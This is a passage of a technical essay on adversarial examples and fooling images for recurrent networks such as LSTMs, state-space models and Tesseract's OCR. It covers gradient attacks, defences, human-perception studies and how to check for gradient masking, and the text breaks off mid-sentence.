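The order in which the LSTM reads the rows may affect the fooling images. The effect of a mutation in the top row must pass through 27 more updates before it reaches the scores, while a mutation in the bottom row affects them in the final update. If the forget gates discard much of the early input, selection will work mainly on the lower rows, and the top of each champion will stay close to its starting noise. Blanking one row at a time and measuring the fall in confidence would show whether this happens. A second LSTM that reads from bottom to top is a useful control, because the important rows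 should then move to the top.

Repetition also affects a row-reading LSTM differently from a convolutional network. Vertical bars, which LeNet tended to label 1, give the LSTM the same 28 numbers at every step. Its hidden state may settle at a fixed value, after which further copies of the row have no effect. Removing some copies could then leave the confidence unchanged even if the network recognises only a local pattern, so the removal test that Nguyen and colleagues used on AlexNet would be harder to interpret.

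A recurrent attention model's glimpses are partly random, so an image can enter the archive because of one lucky run and then stay there. The tester should therefore average the confidence over repeated runs before replacing the current best image.

### How confident a bounded hidden state can be

Every element of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, because it is a gate value below one multiplied by a tanh. It might seem that such a network could not be extremely confident about anything. Suppose the score for class $c$ is $z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$, with $n$ hidden units. Its lead over a rival class $k$ is then limited to

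$$z_c - z_k \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_{c,i} - w_{k,i}| + b_c - b_k \;=\; n\,\bar d + b_c - b_k,$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean absolute difference between the two classes' weights. If the top class leads all $K-1$ rivals by the same margin $m$, its confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}.$$

Reaching 99.99 percent confidence requires a margin of 11.4 with ten classes and 16.1 with a thousand. An LSTM with 128 units, a mean weight difference of 0.2 and equal biases can reach a margin of 25.6, which exceeds both.

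That calculation slightly overestimates the lead, since the hidden state that gives the largest lead over one rival class is not the best one against the other eight. If the weights were independent draws from a normal distribution with the same mean difference, a single state could still give a lead of about 16 over the closest of the nine rivals. The LSTM also has enough steps to get near its limits. The memory cell starts at zero and can grow by less than one per step, so no hidden unit can exceed 0.76 after the first row, but this cap rises to practically one by the 28th.

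Whether any image drives all the units to the right values depends on the trained weights. The network's outputs on real digits are a good guide, because the limit applies to them too. If the network classifies real digits with 99.99 percent confidence, some hidden states evidently produce that confidence, but static may or may not be able to produce similar states.

The limit can matter in a small network. With 56 units, tanh activations and the same mean weight difference, the largest margin is 11.2, which caps the confidence at 99.988 percent. A test that requires 99.99 percent confidence would find no fooling images, even if the network classified static with its maximum confidence.

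Networks built from rectifiers have no such cap. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for almost any input $x$, multiplying it by a large enough number $\alpha$ pushes the network's confidence as close to 100 percent as desired. A rectifier network has only finitely many linear regions, so as $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region it never leaves. The differences between the class scores then grow roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

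Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the effect still appears in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9 percent confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and the networks still classified more than 98 percent of the images with over 95 percent confidence.

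Their theorem should also cover a plain recurrent network with ReLU activations, such as the identity-initialized one that reads digits pixel by pixel, because over a fixed number of steps it is a deep ReLU network that reuses its weights. In an LSTM, by contrast, the gates approach zero or one as the input grows, the hidden state approaches a fixed vector, and the confidence levels off.

Levelling off does not make the confidence low, however. Hein and colleagues show what would, with a theorem about radial basis function networks, whose scores are

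$$f_k(x)=\sum_l a_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

for stored training points $x_l$. Far from all of these points every score approaches zero, so the softmax approaches an equal share for each class. The protection comes from the scores becoming equal, and an LSTM has no built-in tendency to do that. Extreme inputs tend to push its units towards their limits, where large margins are possible.

### Training against fooling images

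Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by training them on fooling images. For MNIST, they added 6,000 images from the pattern-producing search to the training set as an eleventh class and retrained LeNet. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of those, and retrained again, repeating the process through 15 networks. Median confidence in the new images fell as low as 72.5 percent for the fourth network but was back at 99.15 percent for the fifteenth, even though fooling images by then made up about a quarter of the training set.

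On ImageNet, one round seemed to work much better. After retraining with 9,000 fooling images, the median confidence that evolution reached fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the fooling class, so it had partly learned the visual style of pattern-producing networks. Nguyen and colleagues think this style is easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why the remedy failed on MNIST. They ran the second search with the same encoding, so the fall is little evidence of resistance to static or gradient ascent.

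Hein and colleagues avoided a fixed set of fooling images. They filled half of each training batch with smoothed noise and penalised high confidence on it. In the stronger version, an inner search first changes each noise image $z$ by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

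On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average confidence of 82.5 percent on plain noise and 100 percent on noise altered by the search. Training on plain noise lowered these figures to 10.0 and 98.5 percent. Training with the inner search lowered them to 10.0 and 11.2 percent, close to an even split between ten classes, without reducing test accuracy. The network's confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of object, was still 76 percent, so it had not learned to recognise unfamiliar objects in general.

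The same training could be applied to an LSTM, since the formula doesn't depend on convolution. It would help only if the gradients reaching the image are good enough for the inner search to succeed. Otherwise it would amount to training on plain noise, which left the CIFAR-10 network almost as easy to fool as before.

Adversarial training, which uses small changes to real pictures, does not eliminate fooling images. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, that network still classified 88 percent of test digits correctly, while an ordinary convolutional network got none right. But by starting from random noise and following the gradient, Schott and colleagues found unrecognisable images that the adversarially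 trained network assigned to a digit with at least 90 percent probability. An adversarially trained LSTM would have the same weakness, because its training would also cover only small changes to real digits.

Schott and colleagues' own classifier did resist this search. It has a separate generative model for each digit, which tries to reconstruct the image, and it favours the digit whose model explains the image best. With $\ell_y$ for the fit of digit $y$, the probabilities are

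$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)}+\eta\big)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned scale. If no digit fits, the small constant $\eta$ dominates every term and the probabilities become nearly equal. The constant alone is not enough, because the same change to the softmax of ordinary convolutional networks brought no improvement on unrecognisable images.

This result supports Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a classifier that models what the images in each class look like would be harder to fool than one that only separates the classes. But the classifier finds its best reconstruction by an optimisation that blocks ordinary gradients, so a failed gradient search is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed evolutionary search would be. The classifier also scaled poorly, with 54 percent accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10.

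### Whether people see anything in the images

Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognisable without running an experiment to check. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed people 48 of the regular images, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from the set, and asked which was AlexNet's. People picked the right label 74 percent of the time. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88 percent of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. In a test with eight images of static, 81 percent did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks respond to some of the same features.

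Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that the share of people above chance says little about how much they agree. In the 48-label test a participant counted as agreeing after matching AlexNet on just two images, and by that method even blindfolded participants would show about 45 percent agreement. They recalculated the average share of images on which people chose AlexNet's label:

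| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first choice or its second | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Eight images of static, one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |

People evidently match the network's labels more often than chance, but mostly by elimination. When Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all shared an obvious feature with the image, such as a glowing orange curve, agreement was 28.5 percent, against 25 percent by chance. With random alternatives, it was 49.8 percent. People were at chance on the directly encoded MNIST images and on new images of static that Dujmović and colleagues made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18.

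I find this reply convincing on the digits, which are the images that matter most for a first test on an LSTM. Zhou and Firestone (2018, preprint) have a better point about the question the classifier has to answer. They observe that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog, whereas a network has to pick the best label from its list. Some of the regular images do resemble their labels in that weaker sense, but the network's near certainty is still strange.

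The gap between people and machines persisted in later convolutional networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until a network's internal activations matched those produced by a photograph. Ten ImageNet models still assigned the photograph's class to images matched at their last stages, while people choosing among 16 categories were near chance. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several convolutional networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images. This result differs from that of the three-network search by Nguyen and colleagues, probably in part because matching the activations of a real photograph constrains an image much more than maximising one class probability.

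A short human test can compare the LSTM's champions with the convolutional network's. People see both sets in mixed order and label each image as one of the ten digits or "no digit". In a separate round, they must choose a digit. The tester reports how often people choose "no digit" in the first round and how often they match the network's label in the second, where chance is 10 percent. If people match the LSTM's labels clearly more often than the convolutional network's at similar confidence, the LSTM's champions contain more of what people use to recognise a digit.

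## Computing small perturbations through the recurrence

An evolutionary search can find fooling images without gradients because the images can look like anything. An attacker who can change each pixel of a real digit only slightly has much less freedom, so the usual attacks use the gradient of the loss to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. In a recurrent network, that gradient has to pass back through every update of the hidden state.

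### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

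The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the budget back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and keeps every pixel between black and full brightness. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. The attack repeats the step because the gradient approximates the loss only near the current image. In a recurrent network, a change to the first row alters every later hidden state, which changes the slopes used to compute the gradient.

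The steps also have to be large enough to use the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues take 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, so a pixel's value can move by up to 0.4 in total. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) sets each step to $2.5\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, which lets a pixel's value move from one end of the allowed range to the other, a distance of $2\varepsilon$.

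The architecture does not appear in either formula. Both need a differentiable loss and inputs that can take any value in a range, as pixels nearly can. Outside image classification, *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) applies PGD to time series, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) applies it to a state-space forecaster, stopping the attack once a detector would flag it.

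### Going back through the steps

A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, and the chain rule can't be applied directly to a loop. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by unfolding the loop, as engineers already did in training. A network that reads 28 rows becomes a 28-layer network whose layers share the same weights and each receive one row.

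Let $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ be the effect of one state on the next, and $E_t = \partial h_t / \partial x_t$ the effect of an input on the state at its own step. If the scores are $V h_T$ plus a bias, $p$ is the vector of softmax probabilities, and $e_y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = E_t^\top\, J_{t+1}^\top J_{t+2}^\top \cdots J_T^\top\, V^\top (p - e_y)$$

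Backpropagation through time evaluates this from the right. It starts with the error in the probabilities and carries it back one state at a time, computing the gradient for each input along the way. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs, so each PGD step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. In a classifier that averages its outputs over all the time steps, each time step also adds its own error.

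To a first approximation, FGSM raises the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} \right\|_1$$

where the norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient. FGSM uses only the sign, so it moves a pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ even if that pixel's gradient is a thousandth of its neighbour's. A faded gradient means that the change does little, though one so small that the computer rounds it to zero gives the attacker no direction at all.

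Papernot and colleagues were apparently the first to attack networks that read sequences. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM on a network with recurrent connections, but its input had a fixed size. Papernot's main target was an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It turned each word into 128 numbers, which an attacker can't change freely because most combinations don't correspond to a word. Papernot and colleagues therefore computed the gradient and picked the dictionary word that lay most nearly in the direction it indicated.

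Replacing about 9 words in an average review of 71 made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 reviews. These were its training reviews, which it had classified perfectly before the attack, while its accuracy on new reviews was only 78 percent. The attack also left visible errors, such as an ungrammatical sentence in which "Excellent" had replaced the opening "I". The experiment showed that gradients from an unfolded network can guide an attack, but it is poor evidence about small changes that people would overlook.

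### A three-step example

Consider a network whose state is a single number:

$$h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The network reads three inputs and chooses class A if the final state is positive and class B if it is negative. The slope of tanh at each step is $1 - h_t^2$, so the gradient of the final state with respect to the last input is $1 - 0.168^2 \approx 0.97$. Multiplying this by 0.9 and by the slope at step 2 gives 0.87 for the second input. Going back one more step gives 0.75 for the first input.

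| Step | Input | State | Gradient of final state | Attacked input | Attacked state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.077 | 0.87 | −0.2 | −0.110 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.97 | 0.0 | −0.099 |

All three gradients are positive, so an attacker who wants class B lowers every input. With a budget of 0.1, the gradients predict a final state of $0.168 - 0.1 \times (0.75 + 0.87 + 0.97) = -0.091$. The actual final state is −0.099, slightly lower because the slopes changed along the way, and the answer switches from A to B.

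Lowering only one of the three inputs by 0.1 is not enough, because the final state stays between 0.07 and 0.09. Lowering all three by about 0.063 each is sufficient.

In this network FGSM is the best possible attack, because raising any input raises the final state. If the recurrent weight were −0.9, raising the state at step 2 would lower the final state, so an attacker trying to lower the final state should raise the second input and lower the other two. The sign of an input's effect thus depends on how later steps transform it.

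### Whether early or late inputs matter most

Without the tanh, the same recurrence has a simple sum. If the recurrent weight is $a$ and the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the final state moves by

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-a^T}{1-a} \quad (a \neq 1)$$

For 28 steps, the length of a digit read by rows, the totals are:

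| Recurrent weight | Shift in the final state | Share due to the last 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 ε | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 ε | 81% |
| 1 | 28 ε | 50% |
| 1.1 | 134 ε | 21% |

If the recurrent weight is below one, the effect of early inputs fades and the total change levels off, so reading 784 pixels instead of 28 rows would barely increase it. If the weight is one, the total grows with every step, and if it is above one, the earliest inputs matter most. A tanh limits the growth because its output can't change by more than two, but in the three-step example the weight still determines whether early or late inputs matter most. Changing the weight from 0.9 to 0.5 gives gradients of 0.24, 0.50 and 0.99 for the first, second and third inputs, and changing it to 1.2 gives 1.27, 1.10 and 0.93.

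The same factors also carry the digit itself. A network that has forgotten the top rows is immune to changes there, but it can't use them to tell a 1 from a 7 either. Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, express this trade-off as a bound. For a correctly classified image, the label can't change within a Euclidean distance of at least

$$r = \frac{o}{C \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta \,\max \left\| J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \right\|}$$

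Here $o$ measures how far the correct class leads in probability, $C$ collects the input and output weights, $\delta$ is the size of one update, and the maximum is over possible inputs. Smaller products guarantee a larger safe distance, but Lim and colleagues point out that they may also make the gradients vanish and the network harder to train.

A real network has a matrix of recurrent weights, which can stretch some directions of the state and shrink others, so no single number determines whether early or late perturbations have more effect. A tester can compare the two by running PGD on only the top 14 rows of each digit, then on only the bottom 14. The two halves of a digit don't carry equal information, so a second network that reads the rows from bottom to top is again a useful control.

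Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, ran a test of this kind on four agents that control simulated robots from camera images, each with a recurrent state that it updates after every frame. R2-Dreamer was the most robust. Its score, averaged across attacks, random noise and budgets up to 0.12, was 0.81 when they perturbed the second half of an episode, 0.75 for the first half and 0.58 for all of it. Perturbing every second frame gave 0.77, but every fourth frame gave 0.94, so a few clean frames in a row were enough for the state to recover.

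Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the state. They also mention that an early attack has more of the episode left to affect. The agent earns its score throughout the episode, whereas a digit classifier answers once, after the last row. An early change that fades before the end would lower the agent's score but not affect the classifier's answer, so the result doesn't imply that a digit classifier is most vulnerable in the top rows.

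R2-Dreamer also has a convolutional encoder in front of its recurrent state, and both are vulnerable. To train the agent to resist attack, *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* adds the recurrent state to the loss, because that state could still change when training kept only the encoder's output stable.

### Attacking a digit while the network reads it

FGSM and PGD need the whole image before they can change its first row. In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin removed that requirement by treating the attack as a control problem. The network is the system, its hidden state is what the attacker wants to steer, and the perturbation is the steering. Their simplest rule is

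$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(E_t^\top\, \nabla_h Q(h)\big)$$

where $Q$ is a function of the state that grows as the network becomes less sure of the correct class. Each change depends on the current input and the state that earlier changes have already disturbed, so the attacker can add it in real time, for instance to speech.

The rule doesn't account for the effect of later steps. In the three-number example with a recurrent weight of −0.9, the original final state is 0.331. Pushing the state down at every step lowers it to 0.248, while an attack that uses the full gradient lowers it to 0.080. Deka and colleagues compared their rule with a perturbation optimised over a whole signal, on a toy task of telling slow waves from fast ones. There, however, the two perturbations changed sign at about the same points, and both made the network over 94 percent confident in the wrong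 class.

Over 10,000 test digits, the accuracy of their plain row-reading network fell as follows:

| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61.3% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 10.3% |

The last two figures are close to the 10 percent that guessing would achieve, but this remaining accuracy does not mean that the network has any robustness left. A stronger attack could reduce accuracy to zero, especially since this one never uses future rows.

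Deka and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the disturbed states can drift from the original ones. The direct effect of the inputs enters the bound as a factor, while the effect of each state on the next enters through an exponential, so the recurrent weights matter more for restraining the drift. The paper also gives a condition under which the two sets of states would keep separating even after the attack stopped. In a tanh network, this condition can't hold over the whole range of states, because bounded states can't move apart forever. It can at most describe growth during part of a sequence.

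### Digits read one pixel at a time

Lim and colleagues attacked networks that read a digit in 784 steps, all with 128 hidden units. They used FGSM and averaged the results over ten training runs. Several of the networks were designed to keep information over long sequences:

- The antisymmetric RNN restricts its recurrent weights so that signals neither grow nor fade much.
- The exponential RNN uses an orthogonal recurrent matrix, which preserves the length of the state vector it multiplies.
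- The coRNN has units that behave like coupled oscillators.
- The Lipschitz RNN adds a linear term, $A h_{t-1}$, to each update: $h_t = h_{t-1} + \delta\,[A h_{t-1} + \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)]$. Its designers restrict $A$ and $U$ so that nearby states tend to stay close.
- The noisy RNN is a Lipschitz RNN trained with random noise in the hidden state. The noise is absent when it classifies test images.

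The table includes accuracy under random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the noisy RNN, it shows the version trained with more noise.

| Network | Clean | Random noise, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.05 | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric | 97.5% | 45.7% | 24.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| Exponential | 96.7% | 86.7% | 59.3% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| coRNN | 99.1% | 96.6% | 85.5% | 55.9% | 35.1% |
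| Lipschitz | 99.2% | 98.4% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 37.1% |
| Noisy | 99.1% | 98.9% | 95.5% | 86.8% | 70.6% |

As with convolutional networks, random noise does little harm to the Lipschitz RNN and the coRNN, but a computed perturbation of similar size lowers their accuracy by about 40 points. For the antisymmetric RNN, random noise alone halves accuracy. That fits the idea that a network designed to retain all of its input also retains every disturbance. But the coRNN was also designed for long memory and did far better, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

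The number of steps also does not determine robustness by itself. The exponential RNN and the Lipschitz RNN both take 28 times as many steps as the row-reading network of Deka and colleagues. At a perturbation size of 0.05, that network did about as well as the exponential RNN and much worse than the Lipschitz RNN, assuming all these tests scale pixels from 0 to 1, as is usual.

The order of the pixels matters, at least for random noise. When Lim and colleagues trained the networks on pixels shuffled into one fixed order, the noise in the table lowered the antisymmetric RNN's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while the coRNN's fell from 96 to 65 percent. This reversed their earlier ranking, although the digits and the kinds of network were the same. A tester who tries only one pixel order could easily attribute a difference to the update rule when the order caused it.

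The noisy RNN has a large advantage at 0.15, but this was measured with a single-step attack. Training with noise may simply have made a single gradient less reliable for predicting the loss across the perturbation budget. PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, would be the obvious next test.

*Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) includes a PGD test on an easier version of the task, in which the network reads eight pixels at a time in 98 steps. The Lipschitz RNN kept 93.0 percent accuracy, compared with 84.7 for the antisymmetric RNN and 88.5 for a similar network with neither the linear term nor the restrictions on its weights. The attack took only seven steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by no more than 0.07 from its starting point. The per-pixel version of DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an image toward the nearest point where its label changes, lowered the three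 accuracies to 54.1, 44.3 and 44.5 percent. The two attacks may have made changes of different sizes, but the 93 percent clearly depends on the PGD test being mild.

### Stronger attacks on state-space models

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, ran the hardest tests on digits read pixel by pixel. They attacked S4, DSS and S5, which have fixed state-space weights; Mega, which adds attention; and Mamba. The attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3. They used PGD with ten steps of 0.04 and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

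With ordinary training, all five models classified about 99 percent of clean digits correctly. By the end of training, PGD had reduced the accuracy of S4, DSS and S5 to between 0.4 and 2.7 percent, Mega's to 7.9 percent and Mamba's to 19.4 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that attention and input-dependent weights help a model adapt to adversarial examples to some extent. The AutoAttack results are evidence against this, because that attack reduced all five models to zero accuracy. Mamba evidently kept 19 percent under PGD because the ten-step attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

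The same gap was much larger after adversarial training. The Mamba trained on PGD examples had 99.8 percent accuracy under PGD but only 9.8 percent on clean digits. The perturbation budget includes the unchanged digit, so true robust accuracy could be at most 9.8 percent, and accuracy under AutoAttack was again zero. Qi and colleagues think the models had overfitted to the PGD perturbations.

A different method, TRADES, trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy. After this training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 88.4 percent for S4, 80.2 percent for S5 and 52.9 percent for Mamba. All three still classified about 99 percent of clean digits correctly.

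At the same budget, the convolutional figures from Schott and colleagues were zero after ordinary training and 88 percent after adversarial training, and the S4 figures are nearly the same. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed, and S4 is a one-dimensional convolution as well as a recurrence. Mamba, which is not a convolution, also fell to zero after ordinary training. Every network without special training fails at 0.3, so that budget is poor for ranking networks. Budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 would separate them better, but neither Deka and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues attacked a convolutional network alongside their own.

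On CIFAR-10, with each image read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, PGD with a budget of about 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all five ordinarily trained models to below 0.5%, a collapse also seen in convolutional networks.

Qi and colleagues also give a theory of how errors accumulate. For random perturbations with mean $\mu$ and mean square at most $M$, they bound the expected squared change in the output of a sequence of length $L$:

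$$\mu^2 c_1 \sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}|\lambda_i^{\min}|\Big](C_jB_j)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|y'-y\|^2 \;\le\; c_2 M \sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}|\lambda_i^{\max}|\Big](C_jB_j)^2$$

The $\lambda$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix that carries the state forward, $B$ and $C$ are the discretised input and output weights, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model with fixed weights can't avoid some accumulation of error, since the lower bound rises with $L$. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because if the eigenvalues are below one, the products shrink and the sum levels off, as the geometric sum did. The lower bound also depends on the mean perturbation, which is close to zero when an attack raises about as many pixels as it lowers.

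In Mamba, the discretised input weight $\bar B$ approaches zero as the step size $\Delta$ does. Its formula contains the inverse of $\Delta A$, but multiplies it by $e^{\Delta A} - I$, which shrinks at the same rate as $\Delta A$, so $\bar B$ approaches $\Delta B$. They are therefore mistaken in arguing that the error can explode because $\bar B$ grows without limit. However, they also found that after TRADES training on CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and attacked features grew more than fortyfold as it passed through Mamba's state-space part, which still needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that a perturbed pixel changes Mamba's weights as well as its input, and the two changes multiply.

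### Text readers in everyday use

Tesseract, a widely used open-source program that turns images of text into characters, has used LSTMs since version 4. A small convolutional layer processes each line of text first. One LSTM then summarises every column of the result, and three more process the line in sequence, two forwards and one backwards. The network gives probabilities for 111 characters at each position, and a search uses them to find the most likely text.

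Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, tried to make Tesseract read words as their opposites. They had no fixed budget per pixel. For a target text $t'$ they minimised

$$c\, L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(f(x'), t') + \|x - x'\|_2^2$$

The first term is the loss used to train such readers, which sums the probabilities of all possible alignments between the target characters and positions in the image. The second term keeps the altered image close to the original. The attack used 1,000 gradient steps per image.

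The attack altered images of 120 words, each rendered in 16 font styles, so that the text-recognition program Tesseract would read each word as a chosen antonym. In 14 of the styles, it succeeded for at least 90 percent of the words, and the lowest rate was 79 percent, for plain Courier. The average change had about the same Euclidean size as turning two or three white pixels fully black. Altering two words in an email about Afghanistan made Tesseract transcribe a future increase in United States forces as a decrease.

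The recurrence made the attack harder in one respect. Song and Shmatikov note that the change to the first two letters that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", because how the LSTM reads a letter depends on the letters around it. An attacker therefore has to compute the change for the whole line. Printing was also an obstacle, because changes large enough to survive it usually made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. At least one altered word still fooled the program after printing and scanning.

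*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports a later attack, on Tesseract 4.1.1, that needed even smaller changes. It used black-and-white images of 100 four-letter words that Tesseract had read correctly. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. Because Tesseract starts with a convolution, neither attack shows which part of the network caused the errors, but both show that LSTM layers did not protect this widely used program.

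## Checking that apparent robustness is real

When an attack on a recurrent classifier fails, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the attack did not find one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference whose designers had reported robustness to white-box attacks. Seven only made the gradients useless to an attacker, and adapted attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which was not one of the seven, kept 47 percent accuracy under attack.

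This false robustness is called gradient masking, and it can arise unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues list three causes, all of which can occur in a recurrent classifier. Gradients can be missing or wrong because of rounding or a step that has no derivative. They can be random because the model makes random choices at test time. They can also vanish or explode when a model repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into the next, as a recurrent network does by design.

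### Vanishing gradients and saturated units

Suppose a network reads a digit pixel by pixel and each update multiplies an earlier pixel's influence by 0.9. The first pixel's influence passes through 783 further updates, which leaves

$$0.9^{783} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-36}$$

Backpropagation also multiplies by the error in the probabilities, which is about $10^{-4}$ if the network is 99.99 percent confident in the right class. The product, about $10^{-40}$, is too small for single-precision arithmetic to store at full accuracy, and many processors round such numbers to zero. FGSM then leaves the pixel unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero.

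This does no harm to the attack if the influence shrinks everywhere and not just near the current digit. The slope of tanh never exceeds one, so if two hidden states of a plain tanh network receive the same further inputs, the distance between them obeys

$$\|h_t - h'_t\| \le \|U\|\,\|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}\|$$

where $\|U\|$ is the most that the recurrent weights can stretch any vector. If $\|U\|$ is 0.9, the first pixel has practically no effect on any image, and an attack that ignores it loses nothing. If $\|U\|$ is above one, this argument proves nothing. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a sharper test, the matrix measure, which can be negative and so can prove that differences shrink in some cases where a norm cannot.

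A gradient can also vanish at an important pixel. For example, suppose a unit computes $\tanh(40(x - 0.5))$ from a pixel with value 0.2. The input to the tanh is −12, and in single precision the output rounds to exactly −1. Software usually computes the slope of the tanh as one minus the squared output, which here is exactly zero. Yet raising the pixel by 0.3 moves the unit's output from −1 to 0. An LSTM's gates saturate in the same way. A forget gate near zero also blocks the gradient that flows back through the memory cell to all earlier rows, even if a small change to the current row would open the gate.

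A tester can tell the two cases apart by swapping the top rows of one digit for those of another, running the network forwards, and comparing the scores in double precision. If many different swaps leave the scores unchanged, the top rows probably don't matter. If the scores change although the gradient is zero, the top rows have some influence that the gradient doesn't reveal, and the tester still needs to check whether changes within the allowed perturbation size can exploit it.

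### Strengthening the gradient attack

The easiest check is to run the same attack for longer. A tester runs PGD with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, from several random starting points, and counts an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. If accuracy is still falling at the highest number of steps, the attack has not converged. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, while the PGD test of the Lipschitz RNN used seven.

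They also describe two signs that PGD is stuck: FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, or randomly sampling 100,000 or more points within the budget finds errors that PGD missed.

Next, the tester raises the budget, which should make the attack succeed more often. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. The network must give that image a single label, so true robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11 percent on MNIST. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any digit with any other image, so true robust accuracy must be zero. If PGD leaves 40 percent accuracy at 0.5, it has missed adversarial examples that must exist. The noisy RNN would be a good candidate for this check because its accuracy under FGSM is high.

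For a model that makes random choices, one gradient describes only one run. Athalye and colleagues therefore average over many runs at each attack step. If $t$ is a random transformation of the image, then

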